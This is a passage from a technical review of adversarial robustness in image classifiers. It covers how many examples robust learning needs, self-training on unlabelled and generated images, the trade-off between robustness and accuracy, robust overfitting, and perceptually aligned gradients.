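| 25 | 3.8 | 78% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The average absolute value of a standard normal draw is about 0.8, so the attack stops succeeding roughly when ε × 0.8σ/√n falls below 1. This takes n = 0.64ε²σ² examples, or about 14 in this case. Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number needed grows as ε²√d. Quadrupling the number of features d alone therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed, while doubling ε alone quadruples it.

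### Why a better algorithm would not help

Averaging is only one way to learn, and a cleverer method might get by with less. Schmidt and colleagues proved that none can do much better. If nature draws the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution, and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, then the expected robust error of any learning algorithm is at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically a coin toss. The argument goes like this:

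1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is some list m, and what remains unknown about θ is normal noise centred on m.
2. For anyone who has only the training data, a new example of class +1 is therefore a normal draw centred on m, and one of class −1 is a normal draw with the same spread centred on −m.
3. If n is small compared with σ², the entries of m are small. Their typical size is √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the d entries is bigger than that by a factor of about √(2 log d).
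4. If even the largest entry is below ε, the adversary may subtract m from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and no classifier learned from these data can tell them apart.
5. This is possible when n is below about ε²σ² / (2 log d), which is of order ε²√d / log d.

The sufficient and necessary numbers of examples thus differ only by a factor of log d and a constant. The adversary in this argument doesn't need to know the classifier, and makes the same change to every example of a class. The bound therefore also applies when there is no attacker but the centres of the two classes move by up to ε between training and use.

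*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds the same dependence on √d in simplified transformers that receive labelled examples as part of their input and classify a new one without changing their weights. The noise does not grow with d, but the perturbation budget is large enough to cancel almost all of the distance between the classes. One labelled example brings the standard error within any fixed margin of the best possible, while doing the same for the robust error takes on the order of √d examples.

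These theorems are hard to turn into a number for photographs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so √d is only about 55, and the constants are unknown. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that the bound might not hold for real images, because the images may have much less noise than the model assumes, or because prior knowledge of the relevant patterns may be built into the learner, for instance through the network's design.

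### Data that are almost black and white

By 2018 several groups had trained MNIST classifiers that were about 90% accurate under large ℓ∞ changes, which suggests that robustness does not always require far more data. To explain this, Schmidt and colleagues studied a second artificial data set. Each feature is now exactly +1 or −1 and has probability ½ + τ of matching the corresponding entry of yθ, which is also +1 or −1. They set τ to a multiple of d^(−1/4), so one example is again enough for a standard classification error of 1%.

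Suppose d is 10,000 and τ is 0.1, so each feature points to the correct class 60% of the time. If the weights come from a single example, the correct class of a new example has an average score of 400 with a standard deviation of about 100, and the classifier is almost always right. But the absolute values of the weights sum to 10,000, so changing every feature by 0.04 can reduce the average score to zero.

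Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a budget ε below 3τ, learning a robust linear classifier takes at least on the order of ε²d / log d examples. Above 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error. This bound has a factor of d where the bound for the first data set had √d, but the largest budget that a linear classifier can withstand shrinks as d^(−1/4), so at that budget the bound is again on the order of √d / log d.

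Replacing every positive feature with +1 and every negative one with −1 before classifying removes the whole penalty. An adversary who can move each feature by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so this thresholding restores the original example exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error equal to its standard error, which is at most 1%.

So two data sets that are equally easy for standard learning can require very different numbers of examples for robust learning, and for one of them the number depends on which classifiers the learner may use. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness. They also concluded that robustness takes more examples than accuracy alone, and that the number depends on the data's dimension and distribution. They caution that most of the formal results are about simple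 artificial distributions like these two, and most of the experiments use only images.

### Experiments on real images

Schmidt and colleagues found that networks needed many more training images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same standard accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained networks on nested random subsets of each data set. For each subset size and test perturbation limit, they recorded the best accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack across all the network sizes and training perturbation limits they tried. SVHN, with over 600,000 training images, was large enough to show where the curves flatten, and standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

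"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" also tests thresholding. When the first layer of an MNIST network was replaced with a fixed one that pushes grey values towards black or white, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, this layer alone brought the network close to the best robustness known at the time. On CIFAR-10, where colours take the full range of values, thresholding made no noticeable difference. The analysis of the artificial data sets predicted both results. This is better evidence for the theory than the curves of robust accuracy against training set size, because those show how much data existing training methods need, and a better method might need less.

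The clearest sign of a shortage of training examples came from a large network trained on all of CIFAR-10. It classified almost every training picture correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test pictures was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its standard accuracy was about 87%. (The paper mislabels this figure as "test error".) On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with little difference between training and test pictures. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite similar figures for CIFAR-10, 96% on training pictures and 47% on test pictures.

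### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

The theorems so far each concern one kind of data. Learning theorists more often fix a class of classifiers, such as all networks of one design, and ask how many examples guarantee a good result on any distribution. For standard error, this number depends on the class's *VC dimension* V, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the class contains a perfect classifier, on the order of V/t examples are enough to bring the error down to t, and some distributions require that many. A learner that picks any classifier in the class with no mistakes on the training set needs only slightly more.

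A natural way to seek low robust error is to pick a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training set under any allowed change to the inputs. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that this approach can fail completely, even when the class has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfectly robust classifier. Adversarial training is an attempt at this approach.

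Their construction starts from many pictures with the same label, far enough apart that an adversary cannot turn one into another. Every classifier in the class labels all the pictures correctly. But near some of the pictures, each classifier mislabels a point, and no two classifiers mislabel the same point. A learner can find a classifier that is robust on all the training pictures, but this does not show whether it is robust on the others. For any number of training examples, there is a version of this problem in which the classifier the learner chooses has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

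A majority vote of three different classifiers from this class avoids the problem. At most one of them is wrong at any given point, so the vote is right everywhere near the pictures. The vote is not in the class, and theorists call a learner *improper* if it may choose a classifier outside the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every threat model. But the number of examples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with that dimension, so robustness might still need far more examples than accuracy in general.

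Two papers from 2026 ruled this out. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that order V/t examples are enough for a robust error of t, the same as for standard error up to a constant. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved a matching result for classes without a perfectly robust member. Both papers use versions of *bagging*, in which many classifiers learn from random parts of the training set and then vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is short:

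1. For every subset of the training examples, pick a classifier in the class that makes no robust mistakes on that subset. To test the method on a training example, let only the classifiers that never saw it vote. Suppose that q examples fail this test, each at some allowed point near it.
2. For each failed example, at least half of the classifiers that never saw it are wrong at its point, and these come from at least a quarter of all subsets. By counting, at least one subset in 16 gives a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of the q points.
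3. A class with VC dimension V can produce only about (eq/V)^V different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points. One pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must therefore come from a substantial share of all subsets.
4. A classifier is never wrong near an example that it learned from, so every subset behind this pattern leaves out the same q/5 or more examples. At most one subset in 2^(q/5) does that.
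5. If q is much larger than V, steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The numbers work out to q ≤ 60V.

With m training examples, then, the average robust error on a new one is at most about 60V/m.

This is consistent with what Schmidt and colleagues proved. A linear classifier with d weights has a VC dimension of d, so under the new guarantee, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for both standard and robust learning. On the Gaussian data set, standard learning takes one example and robust learning takes on the order of √d, both within the guarantee. In the worst case over all distributions, robustness requires no more data than accuracy does, up to a constant factor. But on some easy distributions, accuracy requires very few examples and robustness requires many more, and photographs may be more like those.

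The guarantee also has little direct relevance to image networks. Their VC dimension grows with the number of weights, which runs into the millions, so order V/t examples is far more than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Voting can also require many training runs. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that uses robust training as a black box must run it at least 2^(V+1) − 1 times, however many examples it has. With fewer runs, its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least one third. For many common classes, including linear classifiers, a number of runs linear or polynomial in V is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would help in practice.

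A weaker robustness goal can also require fewer examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers classifiers that must withstand most of the allowed changes to an input but may fail on a small share ρ of them. For some classes of classifiers, this takes only as many examples as standard learning, even if ρ is tiny, while withstanding every change takes many more. The extra examples are needed to withstand the last few changes, which are the ones an adversary would look for.

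### Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

Because V is so large for networks, many theorists prefer a measure that depends on how large the weights are. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class is the average degree to which its best member can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the n training inputs. A class that can match noise well can also fit a training set without learning anything, so a low complexity guarantees that training and test loss are close. Yin and colleagues calculated the complexity of linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack. If the Euclidean length of the weights is at most W, the attack adds a term of order

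εW√(d/n)

and they proved that no better analysis can remove it. The cause is again the sum of the absolute weights, which can be √d times their Euclidean length. Keeping this term constant when d quadruples takes four times as many examples. If W instead limits the sum of the absolute weights, the term shrinks to εW/√n and the number of features no longer matters. In experiments with 1,000 MNIST pictures, a penalty on that sum did reduce the difference between robust error on training and test pictures.

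For neural networks, Yin and colleagues proved that the complexity under attack also includes a term proportional to ε√(d/n), whereas a known bound for standard training grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. The two results are not fully comparable, because the standard bound assumes an extra limit on the weights. High complexity is also weaker evidence than the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, because it means that some classifier in the class could do much worse on new data than on the training set, but the one that training finds may not.

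Later work has not produced useful numbers for large networks. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) calls existing bounds too loose to guarantee anything in many settings, and adds new ones for networks with one hidden layer. Other researchers, including Yin and colleagues, replaced the adversarial loss with an upper limit that is easier to compute. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that measuring the complexity of this substitute loss cannot bound the *robust generalisation gap* (robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set), because it is a different loss.

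### Unlabelled pictures as a substitute

Even if robustness takes many more pictures, it may not take many more labels. Four groups made this point at about the same time in 2019. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) divides robust error into two parts. The first is the classifier's mistakes on unaltered pictures, which can be measured only with labels. The second is instability, where the classifier's answer changes somewhere in the allowed set, which can be measured without labels. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues got about 13% of unaltered pictures wrong and another 41% wrong only under attack, so most of its robust error was instability.

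Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that on the Gaussian data set unlabelled examples can make up the entire difference. Their method is self-training:

1. Average the few labelled examples to get a first classifier, which is accurate but not robust.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled examples.
3. Average those examples with their guessed labels to get the final classifier.

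Wrong guesses do little harm. If the first classifier is right two times out of three, the wrong labels cancel part of the signal, and the average points towards θ with about a third of its full strength. The noise still shrinks as the number of examples grows, and only the direction of the weights affects the classifier's answers. In the example with a million features, one labelled example gives guesses that are 99.7% correct, so 25 unlabelled examples would do almost as well as 25 labelled ones.

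Carmon and colleagues' guarantee requires only enough labels to reduce the standard error to one third. It requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as their guarantee for learning from labelled examples alone requires labelled ones, and this factor does not grow with d. Uesato and colleagues showed that a single labelled example and order ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar result with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the examples vary most. In 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that a simplified version of their training method also closes the gap with order √d unlabelled examples.

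All of this assumes that the unlabelled examples belong to the two classes. If only half of them do and the rest are pure noise, Carmon and colleagues' analysis requires twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself comes from. A standard network guessed their labels, and a second network trained on everything with TRADES. For SVHN they used the 531,000 extra pictures that come with the data set, with and without the real labels. Their results under PGD attacks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, were these:

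| Training data | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labelled | Robust (published TRADES model) | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, plus 500,000 unlabelled | Robust | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, plus 500,000 unlabelled | Standard | 96.4% | 0% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled | Robust | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN, plus 531,000 unlabelled | Robust | 97.1% | 86.0% |
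| SVHN, plus the same 531,000 labelled | Robust | 97.5% | 86.4% |

On SVHN, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points without their labels and by 11.1 points with them. Uesato and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where training on 4,000 labelled images gave a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with their real labels raised it to 55.5%.

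The CIFAR-10 rows fit the idea that robust networks lack data and standard ones do not. The half million extra pictures raised the standard network's accuracy by only 0.4 points. The robust network trained with them was almost five points more accurate on unaltered pictures than the published TRADES model, and seven points more accurate under attack. It was still 6.7 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the standard network trained on the same data.

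Carmon and colleagues also found that training with 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled pictures beat robust training on all 50,000 labelled ones. The 8,000 figure is probably too low, because they chose the extra pictures with a classifier trained to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. The benefit also shrinks as pictures are added: 100,000 extra pictures gave about half the gain of 500,000. Self-training reduces the number of labels needed, but researchers still have to find the pictures, which for CIFAR-10 meant searching a collection of 80 million. Later researchers have mostly generated their extra pictures instead.

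## Generalisation from a finite training set

Researchers use "generalisation gap" for three different quantities, and extra training data can shrink one while widening another:

- The *standard generalisation gap* is a model's standard accuracy on its training pictures minus its standard accuracy on test pictures.
- The *robust generalisation gap* is the same difference in robust accuracy.
- The *cross gap* is a standard model's accuracy on unaltered test pictures minus a robust model's.

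Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, give CIFAR-10 figures that separate them:

| Accuracy on | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered training pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Unaltered test pictures | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Attacked training pictures | – | 100% |
| Attacked test pictures | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The robust model has a standard generalisation gap of 12.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the standard model, and a robust generalisation gap of 54.2 points. Since both models classify every unaltered training picture correctly, the cross gap of 7.9 points equals the difference between their standard generalisation gaps. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the robust model's loss of accuracy comes from new pictures, which raises the question of whether more data would close the cross gap.

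### Very small training sets

Tsipras and colleagues trained standard models, and robust models with several ℓ2 budgets, on training sets of increasing size. On the smallest training sets, the robust models were more accurate than the standard ones on unaltered test images. The advantage was clear on MNIST and slight on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. It shrank as the training sets grew, and eventually the standard models became more accurate. Robust training with ℓ∞ budgets gave similar results.

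Adversarial training acts here as a *regulariser*, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting coincidental patterns in its training set. In a small set, many pixels correlate weakly with the label by chance. Standard training uses these correlations, but adversarial training discards them because a small change to the image can reverse them. In a large set, most of the remaining weak correlations are real. Standard training gains accuracy from them, but adversarial training still discards them, so the restriction lowers accuracy overall. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the benefit was smaller on photographs because ignoring small pixel changes may matter less for those tasks.

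*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example of the benefit. The task is to estimate the slope w* of a line from points y = w* · x + noise, where x and the noise are standard normal draws. With one training point, the standard estimate is y/x, which equals w* plus noise/x. Because x can be very close to zero, the expected squared error is infinite.

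Suppose an adversary can move x by up to ε. Robust training minimises (|y − wx| + ε|w|)², and with one point the solution is y/x if |x| is above ε and zero otherwise. Points with small |x| would cause the largest errors, so setting the slope to zero for them keeps the expected squared error finite (about 1.2 if w* is 1 and ε is 0.5). With more points, a single small x matters much less, but the penalty on w still pulls the robust slope towards zero. In simulations with up to 20 points, the robust model did better than the standard one at first but worse as points were added, and the gap then grew, even when ε was only 0.05.

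On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Raghunathan and colleagues found that their robust model was more accurate than the standard one when data were scarce, and that the two converged to the same small error as the training set grew. This differs from the results of Tsipras and colleagues, who measured a two-point loss of standard accuracy at the same budget. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the random weights that training starts from. With a different starting scheme, adversarial training converged faster and reached a robust accuracy of 91% with no loss of standard accuracy, while standard training was unaffected. If they are right, Tsipras and colleagues measured a loss because their adversarial training was unfinished.

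Raghunathan and colleagues trained models on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Their robust models trailed the standard ones most with the fewest pictures, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. In the other group's experiments, a robust model trained on only about 100 pictures was sometimes slightly ahead. Both results could fit a single pattern in which the robust model starts ahead, falls behind, and then catches up as pictures are added. This is partly a guess, because the two groups used different networks and norms.

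### How more data can widen the cross gap

Chen and colleagues proved that a cross gap can widen before it narrows, or widen for ever. A version of their model with one feature is enough to see why. The feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2, and the classifier gives it a weight w between −1 and +1. Training goes like this:

1. Multiply each training example's feature by its label and average the results. Call this average u. It approaches 1 as the number of examples n grows.
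2. Standard training chooses w = +1 if u is positive and w = −1 if u is negative.
3. An adversary with budget ε lowers every example's score by ε|w|. Robust training therefore gains from a non-zero weight only if u is further than ε from zero. Otherwise it chooses w = 0.

A weight of +1 gives a standard accuracy of 69.1% and a weight of −1 gives 30.9%. With a weight of zero the classifier can only guess. Averaged over possible training sets, the standard accuracies are:

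| Training examples | Standard | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 0.9 | Robust, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 62.0% | 59.8% | 57.8% |
| 16 | 68.3% | 66.1% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
| 64 | 69.1% | 68.7% | 62.5% | 54.1% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| 1,024 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 50.0% |

With one example, both kinds of training are mostly guesswork, so the gap is small. After 16 examples, u is almost certainly positive, which is all that standard training needs. But at ε = 0.9, robust training needs u above 0.9, which happens only 58% of the time. The cross gap peaks at about 24 examples and then closes slowly. As ε approaches 1, the number of examples at the peak grows without limit. If ε is above 1, more data only makes it more certain that the feature is useless under attack, and the gap grows towards 19 points.

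Chen and colleagues' proof contains a mistake. When u is within ε of zero, they give the feature the full weight with the wrong sign, although a weight of zero does better under attack. With the correct weight, the gap is half the size they state but rises and falls in the same way. Their conclusion that existing adversarial training provably cannot avoid the trade-off is also too strong, since in their theorem the gap disappears with unlimited data whenever ε is small enough.

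Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked whether more data can make the robust model less accurate on unaltered inputs, regardless of the standard model's accuracy. For the same kind of data, they find that more data always helps against a weak adversary but soon hurts against a strong one, as in the last column of the table. For adversaries of intermediate strength, they claim that the error falls, rises and falls again as data is added. This last result depends on the mistaken weight, and with the correct one the robust model improves steadily for every ε below 1. However, they did see a temporary rise in error in a simulation that counts classification mistakes directly and does not use the faulty step.

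Their simplest example of more training data reducing standard accuracy also avoids the mistake. It has ten columns, each with a positive point slightly above a horizontal axis and a negative point equally far below it. The classifier sets a boundary height for each column and leaves it at zero where it has no training example. The adversary can move a point by more than the distance between the two classes. To protect a positive training point, robust training therefore has to lower the boundary in that column below the negative point, which is then misclassified. Each column in the training set ends up with one of its two points misclassified, while the other columns stay perfect. Standard accuracy averages 95% after one example and 67% after ten, and it tends to 50% as more are added.

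This adversary can move a point past the position of the opposite class, which changes the point's true class. The weak regime is a better model of the small changes that people barely notice. In that regime, a robustly trained classifier in this example makes no mistakes on unaltered points, whatever the size of the training set.

### When a good classifier exists but training misses it

Raghunathan and colleagues built a problem in which robust training loses standard accuracy even though a predictor that is both robust and accurate exists. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The correct output is the nearest whole number, plus some noise. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number, so small changes to the input never alter the correct output. The learner fits smooth curves that are flexible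 enough to follow the staircase, with a penalty on bending.

With few examples, standard training fits a straight line. The line is wrong beside the whole numbers, but inputs there are rare, so its average error is low. Robust training has to make the curve flat around every training point. The smoothest curve that does this rises in steps where there are examples and is very inaccurate where there are none. With 40 examples, it did much worse than the line. With 25,000, the training set covered all the steps, and the robust curve was more accurate than the standard one because it also got the rare inputs right.

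The loss occurs because being robust requires a more complicated function, which takes more examples to learn. When the true function was flat instead, so that the robust solution was also the simple one, robust training was better at every sample size because it averaged out some of the noise. Poor optimisation cannot explain the loss, because the fitting problem is convex and so has no false minima for training to get stuck in. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not explain it either, because their data rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust, whereas these data allow one.

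*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyses when extra training points do harm in linear regression. Suppose the true weights on three features are (1, 0, 5) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 5). If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct output, 1, the shortest solution becomes (½, ½, 5). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The correct training point makes the model worse because Euclidean length counts all features equally, while test error depends more on features with higher variance. Adding a correct point cannot increase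 the expected error if all features vary equally and independently.

The remedy is to keep the robust model's predictions close to the standard model's on unattacked inputs. The self-training method of Carmon and colleagues does this by using a standard model to label the extra inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model's standard error is no higher than the standard model's. Its robust error equals its standard error, which is the lowest robust error possible for that standard error.

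On CIFAR-10, with half a million unlabelled pictures and a budget of 8/255, the method removed only part of the loss:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The cross gap fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points when both models used the extra pictures. At small budgets, and for every number of labels tried, the self-trained robust models were more accurate than standard models trained without the extra pictures.

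The loss of standard accuracy also depends on the threat model. Robust training against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% without extra data, and to 95.8% with self-training. Rotated and shifted images resemble pictures a camera might take, so it makes sense that training on them would help.

### Robust overfitting

Standard networks usually keep improving, or at least do not get worse, when training continues after they have fitted the training set. Robust networks do get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this *robust overfitting*. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on test pictures jumped to 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), at epoch 100. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Robust accuracy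 on the training pictures went on rising, but on test pictures it fell to 48.6% by the end. The same thing happened on every data set they tried:

| Data set and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

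These figures come from PGD attacks, so AutoAttack would probably lower them, but the choice of attack can't explain drops this large.

Standard accuracy need not fall when robust accuracy does. When Carmon and colleagues trained robust networks on CIFAR-10 without extra images, robust accuracy dropped towards the end of training while standard accuracy slowly improved. Someone who monitored only standard accuracy would therefore miss the drop in robust accuracy and keep training.

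The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which keeps the version of the network that did best during training. Choosing that version by its test accuracy would inflate the reported accuracy, but Rice and colleagues found that 1,000 images held out from the training set are enough to make the choice. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, against 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set.

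Early stopping also cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. TRADES had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6%, which looked like a large improvement on plain adversarial training, but that figure came from a network saved before training ended. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all the newer algorithms.

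Other standard remedies for overfitting, namely penalising the weights, hiding patches of the training images and blending images together, left the final network less robust than the early-stopped one. Reducing the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the robustness curve and lowered its peak. Larger networks also overfitted, but they were still more robust than smaller ones, both at their best and at the end of training. Having too many weights therefore does not explain the overfitting, and Rice and colleagues did not find a full explanation.

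Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 extra images labelled by a standard model, the best ResNet-18 checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fluctuated a lot late in training, so choosing the checkpoint carefully still mattered.

### Training on generated pictures

The extra pictures don't have to be photographs. A *diffusion model* is a network that learns to turn random noise into pictures like those it was trained on, and it can produce as many as anyone wants. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used one that had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a large network, a WideResNet-70-16, on a mixture of real and generated pictures. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 they report these results, with an earlier network of the same architecture in the first row:

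| Generated pictures | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Standard accuracy rose by about 8 points and robust accuracy by about 14. Some of the gain comes from longer training, but longer training without generated pictures would have led to robust overfitting. According to the paper, the generated pictures eliminated this overfitting. The quality of the pictures also matters. With a million pictures from an older diffusion model, and the same batch size and number of epochs, a network of this design had reached only 88.57% standard accuracy and 63.74% robust accuracy.

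A generator trained on the same 50,000 pictures can still help because it fills in plausible variations between them, and a robust network apparently needs many more of these variations than a standard one. In a test on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy only from 21.56% to 23.40%. One trained on the whole of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, and raised standard accuracy from 51.56% to 65.19%. The second generator had learned from far more real pictures, so much of its benefit probably came from the extra real data.

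Generated images also help certified defences. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that these images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.28 percentage points, mostly in models with a large gap between training and test accuracy. Adding one, five or ten million images nearly eliminated that gap. With little overfitting left, the models also improved when the researchers removed dropout and other safeguards against it.

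Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this approach can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, almost always showing each picture only once. They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of pictures. A, α and β are constants, while B and E depend on picture quality. Adding weights shrinks only the first term and adding pictures shrinks only the second, so increasing just one of them eventually does little to reduce the loss. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

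The best way to divide extra computation between a larger network and more training images depends on the quality of the image generator. With the worst generator, a tenfold increase in computation is best used to train a network about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many images. With one of the best generators, the best factors are 3.6 and 2.7. Using such rules, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the robust accuracy of Wang, Pang and colleagues' method with 20% less training computation, and they reached their record of 74% with more computation.

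The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. This is a long extrapolation from networks that score in the low seventies or below, and a better architecture or training method could change the constants. Wu and colleagues' vision transformers have since exceeded the 74%, but only by about a point.

These results leave the cross gap uncertain, because Wang, Pang and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, compare their networks only with other robust ones.

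## What robust models learn and how closely it matches human perception

A robust model usually loses some standard accuracy, but Tsipras and colleagues argued that it benefits by relying on features of a picture that people also use. Most of the early evidence for this came from looking at images. Later tests with human volunteers and brain recordings gave less favourable results.

### Gradients and the images they lead to

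The simplest measure is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which PGD also follows. It measures how quickly the loss changes as each pixel value changes, so plotting it as an image shows which pixels affect the loss most. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The gradients of standard models looked like noise, while those of robust models traced edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers call gradients that match visible features in this way *perceptually aligned gradients*.

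A gradient describes only tiny changes. To see where it leads, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with much larger ℓ2 budgets than they used in training:

| Data set | Training budget | Budget for these images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 |

A change of length 4.7, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves every value by about 22 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easy to see. With a standard model, the result looked like the original picture plus noise. With a robust model, it took on visible features of another class and could often pass for a member of it. In the paper's examples, an aeroplane turned into a bird and a primate into a dog. Blending the original picture with the final one gave a smooth series of plausible pictures, which until then had mostly required models built to generate images.

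Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory" and judged the images by eye. But the effect does not depend on adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote.

### Rebuilding a picture from its representation

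Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked inside the network. The *representation* R(x) of a picture x is the list of numbers that the second-to-last layer produces, and the last layer is a linear classifier that uses this list. *Representation inversion* starts from one picture, x₁, and adjusts its pixels to match the representation of another, x₂. It looks for the change δ that minimises

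‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

In one test, an image x₁ was adjusted until its representation nearly matched that of another image, x₂. If the representation captured what people see, the adjusted image should look like x₂. With a standard ResNet-50, it still looked almost exactly like x₁. With a robust ResNet-50, it resembled x₂ whatever the starting image, including when the objects came from classes outside the training set.

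Part of this result follows directly from robust training, which should prevent a *small* change from giving x₁ the representation of a very different picture. But Engstrom and colleagues had to change x₁ by much more than the training budget to closely match the robust network's representations, and training guarantees nothing for changes that large.

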